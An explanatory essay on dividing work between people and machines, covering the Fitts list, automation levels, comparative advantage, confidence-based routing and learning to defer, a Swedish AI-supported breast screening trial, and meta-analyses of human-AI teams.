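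Complexity and a distant deadline are therefore weak reasons for giving work to a person. It makes more sense to do so when nobody can define a good answer in advance or check one easily, and people have done better than machines on similar cases in a recent test.

### Other reasons to keep a person

A person may outperform a machine because of what they know about the workplace. An imaging specialist may know, for example, that one of the department's scanners leaves a faint streak on every image. This is an advantage in information rather than ability, and the department can measure it by giving the machine the same information and repeating the test. If the machine then does as well as the specialist, the department can write down what its staff know and give it to the machine. Some knowledge is hard to write down, so the advantage it gives may last.

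People may also be needed to check the work. The Remote Labor Index tested an AI judge as a replacement for its human judges, and the AI judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at almost three times the rate the human judges found. One agent had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model of the building was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in the right software and inspect it. Even if machines got better at the work, people would still need to check it unless machines also got better at checking.

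A hospital may want a doctor to be responsible for every diagnosis, even if a machine makes fewer errors, because patients can ask a doctor for an explanation and a regulator can discipline one. Accuracy tests can't show whether this is worthwhile. If a specialist spends five minutes checking each of 200 screening results a day, the work takes almost 17 hours, as long as reading the scans without the machine. At one minute each, it takes just over three hours, but the specialist is responsible for results they had little time to examine.

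A designer should record which of these reasons applies. If the reason is ability, a better machine may change the allocation. If it is context, better notes may be enough to change it. If it is to keep somebody responsible, the decision still holds when the machine's score improves. Finding out whether a person and a machine would do better together than either would alone takes a different kind of test.

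### The Fitts list in late 2026

To see whether the Fitts list is out of date, de Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked 249 engineering students whether they thought people or machines were better at each of the list's eleven functions. They put the same questions online to 2,948 people in 103 countries. Respondents thought machines had overtaken people in detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns and remembering things for a long time. The 1951 report had anticipated some of these changes.

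Such a survey can show what people believe, which is useful because staff may refuse a machine that they wrongly think is poor, or trust one that they wrongly think is good. It cannot show who performs better, because the respondents did not watch anyone do the work and may have pictured different machines, such as a telescope or a phone. Agreement among thousands of people does not correct for this. The survey is also too old to show what people think of today's AI.

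More recent evidence bears on the other human strengths, such as improvising. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, describes how its author asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, a task for which the author knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games. Machines are weaker at recalling the relevant fact. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that the model sometimes cited research "with only shallow contextual relevance".

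The table compares the 1951 statements with this evidence and with what ordinary instruments and computers can do. The verdicts apply to machines in general, so a designer would still need to test any particular machine.

| Function | Better performer in 1951 | Does it still hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | People | No | Instruments can register a single particle of light |
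| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People | Not in general | Software can match or beat people at many recognition tasks, including some with faces |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | Not in general | AI agents can work out procedures that nobody planned for |
| Storing a great deal of information and recalling the relevant part | People | Partly | Machines store more, but may retrieve something that only looks relevant |
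| Reasoning inductively | People | Not in general | In *TasteVal*, the best model learned from experiments more efficiently than the best experts |
| Exercising judgment | People | Partly | Models fell short of Epoch's standards, but did well where the goal was clear |
| Responding quickly and applying great force precisely | Machines | Yes | Human reaction times have not improved |
| Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Yes | Machines do not get bored, though an AI model's answers may vary |
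| Storing information briefly and erasing it completely | Machines | Yes | Ordinary computer memory does this |
| Reasoning deductively, including computation | Machines | Yes | AI models can now find proofs as well as calculate |
| Doing many different things at once | Machines | Yes | METR's agents ran experiments in parallel on 32 processors |

De Winter and Dodou quote two critics of the list, Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who in 2002 rejected the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". The changes in the human half of the table support their objection. Dekker and Woods also told designers to stop asking who does what, but designers can still measure a strength that changes, as long as they repeat the measurement.

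All five statements in favour of machines still hold, but any one machine may not have all five strengths. An automatic valve can respond in a fraction of a second but cannot design an experiment. An AI agent that designs experiments well may need hours to do it. A designer who assumes that one machine has both the valve's speed and the agent's reasoning may give it an urgent decision that it cannot make in time.

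## Assigning whole functions

A designer learns from tests on real cases how well and how quickly a person or machine does each function, but also needs a rule for turning those results into jobs. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three rules, following a classification that the engineer William Rouse published in 1991. The designer can automate everything a machine can do and leave people the rest, choose the cheapest arrangement, or give each function to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. Different rules can produce very different jobs from the same list of functions.

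### Three rules and the jobs they produce

Researchers call the rule of automating everything possible "leftover allocation", because people get whatever remains. The remaining functions may have nothing in common except that nobody has managed to automate them. In a Japanese text, *機能配分* ("Function allocation", 2018), Inagaki warned that machines may take all the manageable work and leave people only the troublesome kind. In an imaging department, a specialist might lose the routine scans and spend the whole day on patients whose test results conflict. The rule also doesn't require machines to do the work well. A designer who followed it strictly would assign scans even to a program that reads them badly.

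Under economic allocation, the designer looks for the arrangement that costs least to build and run. If a clerical task takes 1,000 hours a year, a clerk paid $30 an hour costs $30,000. If a program would cost $50,000 a year, the clerk keeps the task, however dull it is. Inagaki compares such work to that of the factory worker in Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times* who endlessly tightens bolts on a conveyor belt. Dividing work by cost can also leave one person with several unrelated tasks. Because the tasks follow no pattern, that person may wrongly assume that the machine is handling one of them.

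Comparison allocation, the rule that readers drew from the Fitts list, at least takes human abilities into account. Its weakness is that it considers each function separately. Inagaki imagines ten tasks that a person does better than a machine. The person manages one easily and two with some effort, but each additional task leaves less time to spare, and eventually some never get started. It would then be better to give one of those to the machine, even though the machine is worse at it. The rule does not allow for this, or for a person who is better in the morning and tired by the evening. Inagaki adds that people may lose their advantage under time pressure.

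All three rules leave out whether people enjoy the work, but managers may take it into account. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026), 200 people played a manager assigning projects to either a human worker or an AI system. For each project, participants saw how accurate the worker and the AI were likely to be, and how much the worker would enjoy it compared with their other work. On average, about 3.5 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, for example, participants tended to choose the human only when the enjoyment score was above about 35.

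In a second experiment with 600 people, this exchange rate rose from about 3 points when the stakes were low to about 6 when they were high. Participants still gave enjoyment some weight in high-stakes projects, but less. The workers were hypothetical, so a real employer who had to deal with the errors might choose differently. Collins and colleagues also gave the task to 21 language models, and for most of them the exchange rate depended on the stakes much more than it did for people. A company that lets a language model assign its work may therefore get a different division from the one its managers would have chosen.

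### Dividing one function between a person and a machine

All three rules assign each function to a single performer, which is often impractical. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* notes that complete automation is rarely both necessary and achievable, so people and machines share most tasks. In 2000 the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed describing this sharing by dividing a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

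Inagaki illustrates the stages with equipment from aircraft cockpits. When an engine catches fire during take-off, sensors detect it, but the system may delay the fire bell until the aircraft reaches 400 feet. The machine therefore acquires the information and controls when the pilots hear it. A ground warning system analyses information by comparing the aircraft's position and height with a terrain database, then colours the map to show how high the ground is. A collision avoidance system also selects an action and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but the system Inagaki describes cannot move the controls itself.

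Inagaki describes the degree of automation with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank introduced in 1978. The last column of the table follows from their definitions.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one action | No action |
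| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The computer acts |

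For time-critical decisions, the biggest change is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the action doesn't happen until a person approves it, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

One function can combine several levels. For a suspected stroke, software might fetch the patient's earlier scans and tell the specialist it has done so (level 7), suggest one diagnosis (level 4) and alert the treatment team unless the specialist objects within two minutes (level 6). Recording the level of each stage shows where the function has to wait for a person. Here it waits at the diagnosis, so fetching the scans faster may not be enough to meet the deadline.

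A failure at one stage can also undo good work at the others. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali in Colombia when its warning system detected the ground ahead. The pilots immediately began to climb at full thrust, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes, which they had extended earlier for the descent. The aircraft crashed even though the system had detected the danger and the pilots had chosen the right response. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine why a pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes at once.

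Designers can use the stages and levels to describe an arrangement, but not to choose one. Models built on them have also not reliably predicted how operators behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher's criticism, agreed that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. A designer would still have to test the chosen arrangement with the people who will use it.

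The best arrangement may also change during the work. Pilots usually control both the aircraft's direction and its height during take-off. They may hand control of height to the automatic equipment during the climb, hand over direction too while cruising, and take one back for the descent. If each function had to stay with one performer for the whole flight, there would be only four designs, with the pilots controlling both functions, direction only, height only, or neither. Inagaki considers none of them practical, and concludes that designers should decide who performs each function and when.

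### Comparative advantage

Inagaki's overloaded worker shows that it matters what else a performer could be doing. Economists account for this with comparative advantage, the rule that a task goes to whichever performer gives up the least other work to do it, even if another performer is better at every task.

Suppose an imaging department has one specialist and one machine that are equally accurate. Its complex reviews take less time than those in the earlier example. In an hour, the specialist and the machine can each do either of the amounts below, or a mixture.

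| | Complex reviews an hour | Routine reads an hour | Routine reads given up for each complex review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 4 | 12 | 12 ÷ 4 = 3 |
| Machine | 10 | 120 | 120 ÷ 10 = 12 |

The machine is faster at both routine reads and complex reviews, so under comparison allocation by speed it would get both. But in the time it takes to do one complex review, the machine could do 12 routine reads, while the specialist could do only 3 in the time one takes them. Under comparative advantage, the specialist therefore does the complex reviews, despite being slower at them.

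Suppose the department needs 4 complex reviews an hour and as many routine reads as possible. If the specialist does the reviews, the machine can do 120 routine reads. If the machine does the reviews, they take 24 minutes, leaving it 36 minutes for 72 routine reads. The specialist can add 12, for a total of 84. Giving the reviews to the specialist therefore produces 36 more routine reads an hour.

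This is a better argument for leaving complex work to people than the Fitts list, because it can still hold after machines become better at everything. But it doesn't guarantee people the complex work. If the machine improved to 60 complex reviews an hour, each would take it only as long as 2 routine reads. The specialist should then do routine reads and leave the complex reviews to the machine.

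The argument also depends on machine capacity being scarce. If the department needs only 60 routine reads an hour, the machine can do them in 30 minutes and the 4 complex reviews in another 24. That leaves 6 minutes of the hour unused, so giving the reviews to the specialist adds no output.

If the department can rent as much machine time as it wants, the best division of work depends on the price. Suppose the specialist costs $60 an hour, or $15 for a complex review and $5 for a routine read. The machine is cheaper for complex reviews if it costs less than $150 an hour, and for routine reads if it costs less than $600. Between those prices, the department saves money by dividing the work as before. Below $150, it saves money by giving the machine everything. Software that costs a few dollars an hour to run would be far below that, so the department would need another reason to keep the specialist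 on complex reviews, such as wanting a doctor to be responsible for the diagnosis.

### The same work with a 10-minute deadline

Now suppose that machine capacity is scarce again, but every complex review is an emergency whose result is useful only within 10 minutes of the scan. At the rates above, a review takes the specialist 15 minutes and the machine 6. The hourly rates have not changed, so in the time a review takes, the specialist could still do 3 routine reads and the machine 12. Under comparative advantage, the specialist should still do the reviews, but every result would be five minutes late.

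The calculation is wrong because it counts every review the specialist finishes, including those that arrive too late. If the department counts only results that arrive in time, the specialist's rate falls from 4 complex reviews an hour to none. Hiring more specialists would not help unless they could split a review between them. Ten specialists working separately could finish 40 reviews an hour, but each review would take just as long as before and still arrive late.

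The machine therefore has to do the emergencies. If four arrive in an hour, meeting the deadline reduces the number of routine reads the department can complete in that hour from 120 to 84. If two emergencies arrive together, even the machine will be late with the second, which it finishes after 12 minutes.

Inagaki reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in 1999. According to a summary published by Taylor & Francis, the model assigns a task to automation when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available, and to the person otherwise. In the imaging department, the specialist can therefore keep any complex non-emergency reviews, as long as someone or something can separate them from the emergencies on arrival.

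### The case against comparing people with machines

These calculations assume that a designer can measure people and machines on the same scale. Nehemiah Jordan objected to this in 1963. De Winter and Dodou point out that he accepted the facts in the versions of the Fitts list that existed then. He rejected how designers used them. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine. Engineers could then presumably build a machine to do it, as Fitts had recognised a year earlier, and the person would become unnecessary. Jordan thought that people and machines were complementary, so designers should work out how to combine them. Sheridan later concluded from this that designers should keep the facts about what each does best but stop comparing the two.

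Jordan's conclusion does not always follow. The specialist in the example is comparable with the machine and slower at everything, yet the department gets more done by employing both, as long as machine capacity is scarce. If it is plentiful and cheap, a designer who relies on comparison alone will remove the person, as Jordan feared. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities that nobody can describe in mechanical terms, such as inductive reasoning. This reply is weaker now that machines can reason inductively.

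Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, make a different objection. "MABA-MABA" is a nickname for the Fitts list, short for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that automating one part of a job changes how people do the rest and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer cannot simply swap a machine for a person. They want designers to ask how people and machines can "get along together".

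One control-room device, for example, hid a leak from the operator by keeping the coolant level steady. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that comparing people with machines encouraged designers to use training, design and automation to make people perform as reliably as machines.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that predicts which functions designers will automate, not as a set of instructions. They argue that in aircraft, robots and cars, machines have mostly taken over routine work and left people to diagnose problems and plan, as the list predicts. They accept that theories of complementarity, in which people and machines cooperate, help designers see what to consider, but complain that these theories give no explicit answer about whether to automate a function. The theories are also hard to test against data.

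The complaint about the missing rule is fair, but the successful predictions are weaker evidence than they appear. Designers have read the list since 1951, so some may have divided work this way because of it. Leftover allocation would also have produced much the same pattern, because for decades machines could not do most of the work that people did better. To distinguish leftover allocation from allocation by comparative strength, one would need to check whether designers automate functions that machines can do but people do better. De Winter and Dodou also go beyond prediction when they write that a function "must be automated" if the machine surpasses the human, which is the kind of instruction that critics attack.

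Neither side has given designers a complete method. Cummings (2014) wrote in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that people had recognised the problem for more than 60 years but made little progress on it. Comparing strengths gives a designer a first answer, but Dekker and Woods give a good reason to distrust that answer until somebody has watched people do the work left to them.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) makes one form of complementarity easier to test by defining it as a person and a machine being more accurate together than either is alone. It shows that this depends on each being able to correct the other's mistakes. Suppose the machine is right in 90 of 100 cases and the person in 80, and their shared answer is final whenever they agree. If the person corrects 6 of the machine's errors but overrules it in 4 cases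 where it was right, together they get 92 right, which is better than either alone. If the person corrects 3 errors and wrongly overrules the machine in 5 cases, they get 88 right, and it would be better to use the machine alone.

De Winter and Dodou's complaint that nobody can test complementarity is therefore less convincing than it was in 2011. The test needs results from people and machines already working together, so it is more useful for checking a division of work than for choosing one. It also measures only accuracy, and would count a correct answer even if it came too late. In seven sets of clinical data, Campagner and colleagues found that people could become less likely to correct the machine when it was much more accurate than they were. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a related mathematical model in which combining the two improves results only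 when the machine is moderately capable. A weak machine can mislead a person who treats its advice as independent of what they already know, while a very strong one does better alone.

### Dividing a physical task with a robot

Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, tested the list by dividing a task between a person and a robot in four ways. The task imitated polishing a damaged surface. Black rectangles on a screen represented the damage, and participants removed them by placing a tool over them and pressing down. Pressing where no damage remained created new damage. Each of the 26 participants tried all four arrangements and had to work as quickly as possible while causing little new damage.

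Mol and colleagues expected the best results when the person positioned the tool and the robot pressed. Positioning draws on human perception and adaptability, and applying force smoothly and precisely is one of the machine strengths on the list. The table gives median times, damage and independence ratings, and average usefulness ratings. One fully damaged pixel counts as 100 points of damage.

| Who positions the tool | Who presses | Time | New damage, in points | Usefulness of the arrangement (−2 to 2) | How independent participants felt (1 to 21) |
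|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 110 seconds | 0 | 0.18 | 20.5 |
| Person | Robot | 113 seconds | 21 | 1.04 | 18.5 |
| Robot | Person | 109 seconds | 12,368 | −0.01 | 6.5 |
| Robot | Robot | 91 seconds | 5,269 | 0.66 | 4.5 |

As the list predicted, the better of the two splits was for the person to position the tool and the robot to press. Participants caused much less damage this way than in the reverse arrangement and found the work less frustrating and less physically demanding, though the times were similar. This split was no faster or more accurate than working by hand, but it took less physical effort, and participants rated it as more useful and satisfying.

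The robot working alone was the fastest. Its median damage was higher than in either arrangement where the person positioned the tool, although Mol and colleagues write that it caused the least damage. These differences were not statistically significant, and the robot's results varied less. The comparison is a poor guide to what robots can do, because the researchers tuned this one to work near the limits of human performance. They also programmed it to make occasional mistakes, which participants had to stop by pressing a button, so part of the damage depended on how quickly participants noticed.

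The experiment also supports Dekker and Woods. Participants had to press down both when they worked by hand and when the robot positioned the tool, so a list of functions would describe their pressing the same way in both cases. But when the robot chose the path, they had to adjust their force to its movements. The median frustration score rose from 24 to 66 out of 100. New damage also rose, although that difference was not quite statistically significant. A designer who tested pressing only while people also controlled the tool's position would have missed this problem.

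Most of the participants were young men, and each used the robot only briefly, so factory workers might react differently after months of supervising one. The experiment also involved no time-critical decisions. Participants tried to work quickly, but the damage stayed until they removed it, so a slow participant could still finish the job.

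## Sending each case to a person or a machine

Cases within a single function can vary widely in difficulty. A program that reads most screening scans better than a specialist may do badly on the few where an implant hides part of the breast. A designer can therefore use routing, in which a rule sends each case to a person or a machine. Usually the machine handles the cases on which it reports high confidence and passes the rest to a person.

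Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that designers have to choose which cases an algorithm gets, as well as find out whether people or algorithms do the task better. To choose, they need to estimate how likely the person and the machine each are to be wrong on each case. Average scores are not enough for this, because a person and a machine that are both right 90 per cent of the time may fail on the same cases, and then routing cases between them won't improve accuracy. If they fail on entirely different cases, a perfect routing rule would get every case right.

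### The basic rule

A designer should pass a case on when the machine's expected error cost is higher than the person's expected error cost plus the cost of the person's time. An expected error cost is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. If *m* is the machine's chance of being wrong, *h* the person's, *c* the cost of an error and *t* the cost of the person's time, the rule is to pass the case on when

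*mc* > *hc* + *t*, or equivalently *m* − *h* > *t*/*c*.

In the second form, the person has to be better than the machine by a margin, which is larger when time is scarce and smaller when errors do more harm. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the same rule in terms of a fee, so that consulting an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee.

Suppose an error on a screening scan costs an imaging department $500 on average. A specialist who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes on each scan, so each reading costs $5. The department should therefore use the specialist for any scan where the specialist's chance of error is more than 1 percentage point below the machine's.

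| Machine's confidence | Scans a day | Machine wrong | Specialist wrong | Expected cost with the machine | Expected cost with the specialist | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 140 | 1% | 2% | $5 | $15 | Machine |
| Medium | 30 | 6% | 3% | $30 | $20 | Specialist |
| Low | 20 | 20% | 8% | $100 | $45 | Specialist |
| Low, because the image is blurred | 10 | 30% | 30% | $150 | $155 | Machine |

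The machine alone would make about 10.2 errors a day and the specialist alone 8.3. Routing would reduce the errors to 6.9 a day, and the specialist would read only 50 scans, which takes a little over four hours instead of almost 17.

The blurred scans show why the machine's confidence alone is not enough to decide where to send a case. A department that passed on every low-confidence scan would send these to the specialist, who reads them no better than the machine does. Retaking the image would help more.

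### When people can take only a fixed number of cases

If the specialist has time for only 25 scans a day, they should take all 20 clear low-confidence scans and five medium-confidence ones, because passing on a low-confidence scan saves $55 and passing on a medium-confidence one saves $10. The machine then keeps 25 medium-confidence scans that it would otherwise have passed on, and the expected number of errors rises from 6.9 to about 7.7.

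The rule still works if the department counts the specialist's time at a higher price. Each reading costs $5 in wages and takes a slot that could have saved $10 on another scan, so the effective price is $15. At that price, a medium-confidence scan is only just worth sending to the specialist.

The order can change if some cases take longer. If a low-confidence scan took 30 minutes, the specialist's time would cost $30 and passing it on would save only $30, or $1 a minute. A medium-confidence scan would save $2 a minute, so it should go first.

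A department can rank cases this way only if it has all the day's scans at once. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for cases that arrive one at a time. The rule still compares the expected loss from machine error with the burden of a review, but that burden now includes the review's effect on later cases, so it rises when earlier cases are still waiting. The model assumes that the experts are always right. In the imaging department, a rule based on that assumption would send the blurred scans to the specialist for no benefit.

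Each member of staff can also take only a limited number of cases. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) contrasts such individual limits with a single overall budget, under which every case could go to one cheap and accurate model. Suppose two specialists can each read 25 scans, and only one has experience with implants. If 40 of the day's 50 difficult scans show implants, 15 of those will go to the other specialist or stay with the machine, even though the two can read 50 scans between them.

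### Training the machine and the rule together

In these examples the program already exists and the department chooses a rule for using it. A research method called learning to defer trains the program and the rule together. It grew out of work on classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) that can decline to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) traces that work to a 1970 study of the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the share of cases it declines. Early versions often set a fixed penalty for declining, regardless of how good the person who took the case next was. According to *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), the first learning-to-defer framework, in 2018, included the human expert's decision in that penalty.

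The system has two parts, which *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) calls a classifier and a rejector. The classifier predicts the answer, and the rejector chooses either the classifier or one of the experts to decide the case. The training data are past cases, each with the correct answer and an expert's answer. The training score counts the classifier's errors only on the cases assigned to it. On cases assigned to an expert, the score counts the expert's errors and, in some versions, a fee. Minimising this score is computationally hard, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute that leads to the same decisions when there is enough data.

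Because the classifier's mistakes on cases passed to a person do not count, it can specialise in the others. Suppose half of a department's scans come from an old scanner and half from a new one. A small classifier can be right on 85 per cent of both, or on 95 per cent of the new scanner's images and 60 per cent of the old one's. A specialist is right on 90 per cent of either but has time for only half the scans. A developer who trained the classifier by itself would choose the first version, because its average is higher. With the specialist reading half the scans, the department would get 87.5 per cent right. A developer who trained the classifier together with the rule for passing on cases could find the second version, and send the old scanner's images to the specialist. The department would then get 92.5 per cent right.

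The disadvantage is that the program then depends on the experts whose answers it learned from. If those experts leave, their replacements may be weak on the cases the program never learned to handle. Raghu and colleagues used a simpler approach. They trained the algorithm without the expert, then compared estimates of how uncertain the algorithm and the expert were. That would suit a hospital that buys its software and cannot retrain it.

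### A trial in breast screening

A large Swedish trial tested a cautious form of routing on work that can wait. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists, and most women screened have no cancer. The researchers used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Scans that the program failed to score also went to two radiologists. For scores of 8 and above, the program also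 marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the scan without the marks.

The radiologists made the final decision in every case. They were told to recall women in roughly the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women.

| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
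|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Only 7.2 per cent of the scans scored 10, so nearly all the reduction in readings came from dropping the second reading for the rest.

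The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports a rate 12 per cent lower in the AI group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a reduction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the difference could be due to chance. The result does rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, which was the researchers' aim.

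Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Part of the difference may be chance. AI-supported screening probably also found some cancers years earlier than they otherwise would have been, and some that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones, which doctors generally want to find early. They found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue.

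The program both set the number of readers and helped them read the scans, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. Removing a second reader cannot by itself reveal more cancers, so the extra detections probably came from the scores and the marks. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial is good evidence for using a machine to set how much human attention a case gets, but not for using it to clear patients alone. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

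Time pressure played little part. Most of the women came for screening every 18 months to two years, and radiologists could refer a difficult scan to a meeting where two of them looked at it again. They referred 3.8 per cent of the scans in the AI group.

### Do people and machines do better together?

With routing, either the person or the machine decides each case. Many workplaces instead have the machine advise on every case and a person decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on this kind of arrangement. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI alone.

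Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations in tasks where people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 in creative tasks such as writing. The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was.

The benefit of working together also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

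These losses are weaker evidence against routing than they may seem, because in more than 95 per cent of the arrangements a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but with so few experiments it could be due to chance. For the hotel reviews, sending every case to the AI would have scored four points more than the combination did.

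The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to search for studies, extract the results and update the averages as new work appears. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. With these newer systems, combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but still fell 0.35 short of whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, which the 2024 analysis had not been able to establish. This is encouraging, but the researchers compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

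Averages like these also mix very different arrangements. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, point out that studies use "team" both for one person taking advice from an AI and for several people coordinating around one. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers into five types of team and doubted whether findings from one type apply to another. A hospital can take the averages as a warning, but it still has to compare its own arrangement with the person working alone and the machine working alone.

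Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, offer a framework for designing teams of people and machines that do better than either alone. They organise it around how a team reasons, remembers and directs its attention. For example, an AI system might retrieve earlier decisions and scan large amounts of data while people interpret unusual cases and settle conflicts between values. They expect the largest gains in complex, uncertain tasks where people and machines make different mistakes. They think the machine alone often does best in well-defined tasks.

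They recommend sending a case to a person when the machine's confidence falls below a set threshold, and adjusting the threshold after reviewing errors. They also suggest requiring a person and the machine to agree before a critical action. In their banking example, AI scores loan applications and human officers decide the borderline ones.

In the bank example, a person can't always judge a borderline case better than the machine. If the machine correctly gives an applicant an even chance of repaying, and the officer has the same information, the officer can only guess. Passing the case on helps if the officer can find out something new, such as why the applicant's income fell last year. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes a similar point about advice from an AI to a person, which helps partly by adding to what the person already knows. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge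 that much of their evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and prototypes, so their framework is better for suggesting arrangements to test than for predicting which will work.

### Confident errors

Routing by confidence depends on calibration, meaning that the machine is right in about 90 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 90 per cent. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* lists this as the first condition for a person and a machine to do better together than either alone. One way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how many answers agree, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

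Gonzalez and colleagues warn that AI systems can fail silently, with high confidence, in unfamiliar conditions. If the imaging department bought a new scanner, the machine's error rate on high-confidence scans might rise from 1 to 4 per cent. Each of these scans would then have an expected cost of $20 with the machine and $15 with the specialist, so all 140 should go to the specialist. The department would not know that the error rate had risen, because nobody checks the scans left to the machine.

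Showing people the confidence score may not solve the problem either. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people took confidence scores or fluent wording as evidence that an answer was correct.

A system that learns its rule from experience can make the same mistake permanent. Saketos and colleagues studied systems in which only an expert's review shows whether the machine was right. If the machine is right 70 per cent of the time at some level of confidence, there is about a one in three chance that its first three reviewed answers at that level are all correct. A system that relied on this record alone might stop sending such cases to experts, and so never get the reviews that would reveal its error. Their algorithm avoids this by initially treating the machine as always wrong, then raising a deliberately low estimate of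 its accuracy as reviews come in.

That protects against early luck but not against a new scanner, because the model assumes the machine's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. The department could also have the specialist read five randomly chosen high-confidence scans a day, which would take 25 minutes and cover 100 scans in 20 days. At a 4 per cent error rate, the department should expect to find about four errors. If the true rate were still 1 per cent, the chance of finding four or more would be only about 2 per cent.

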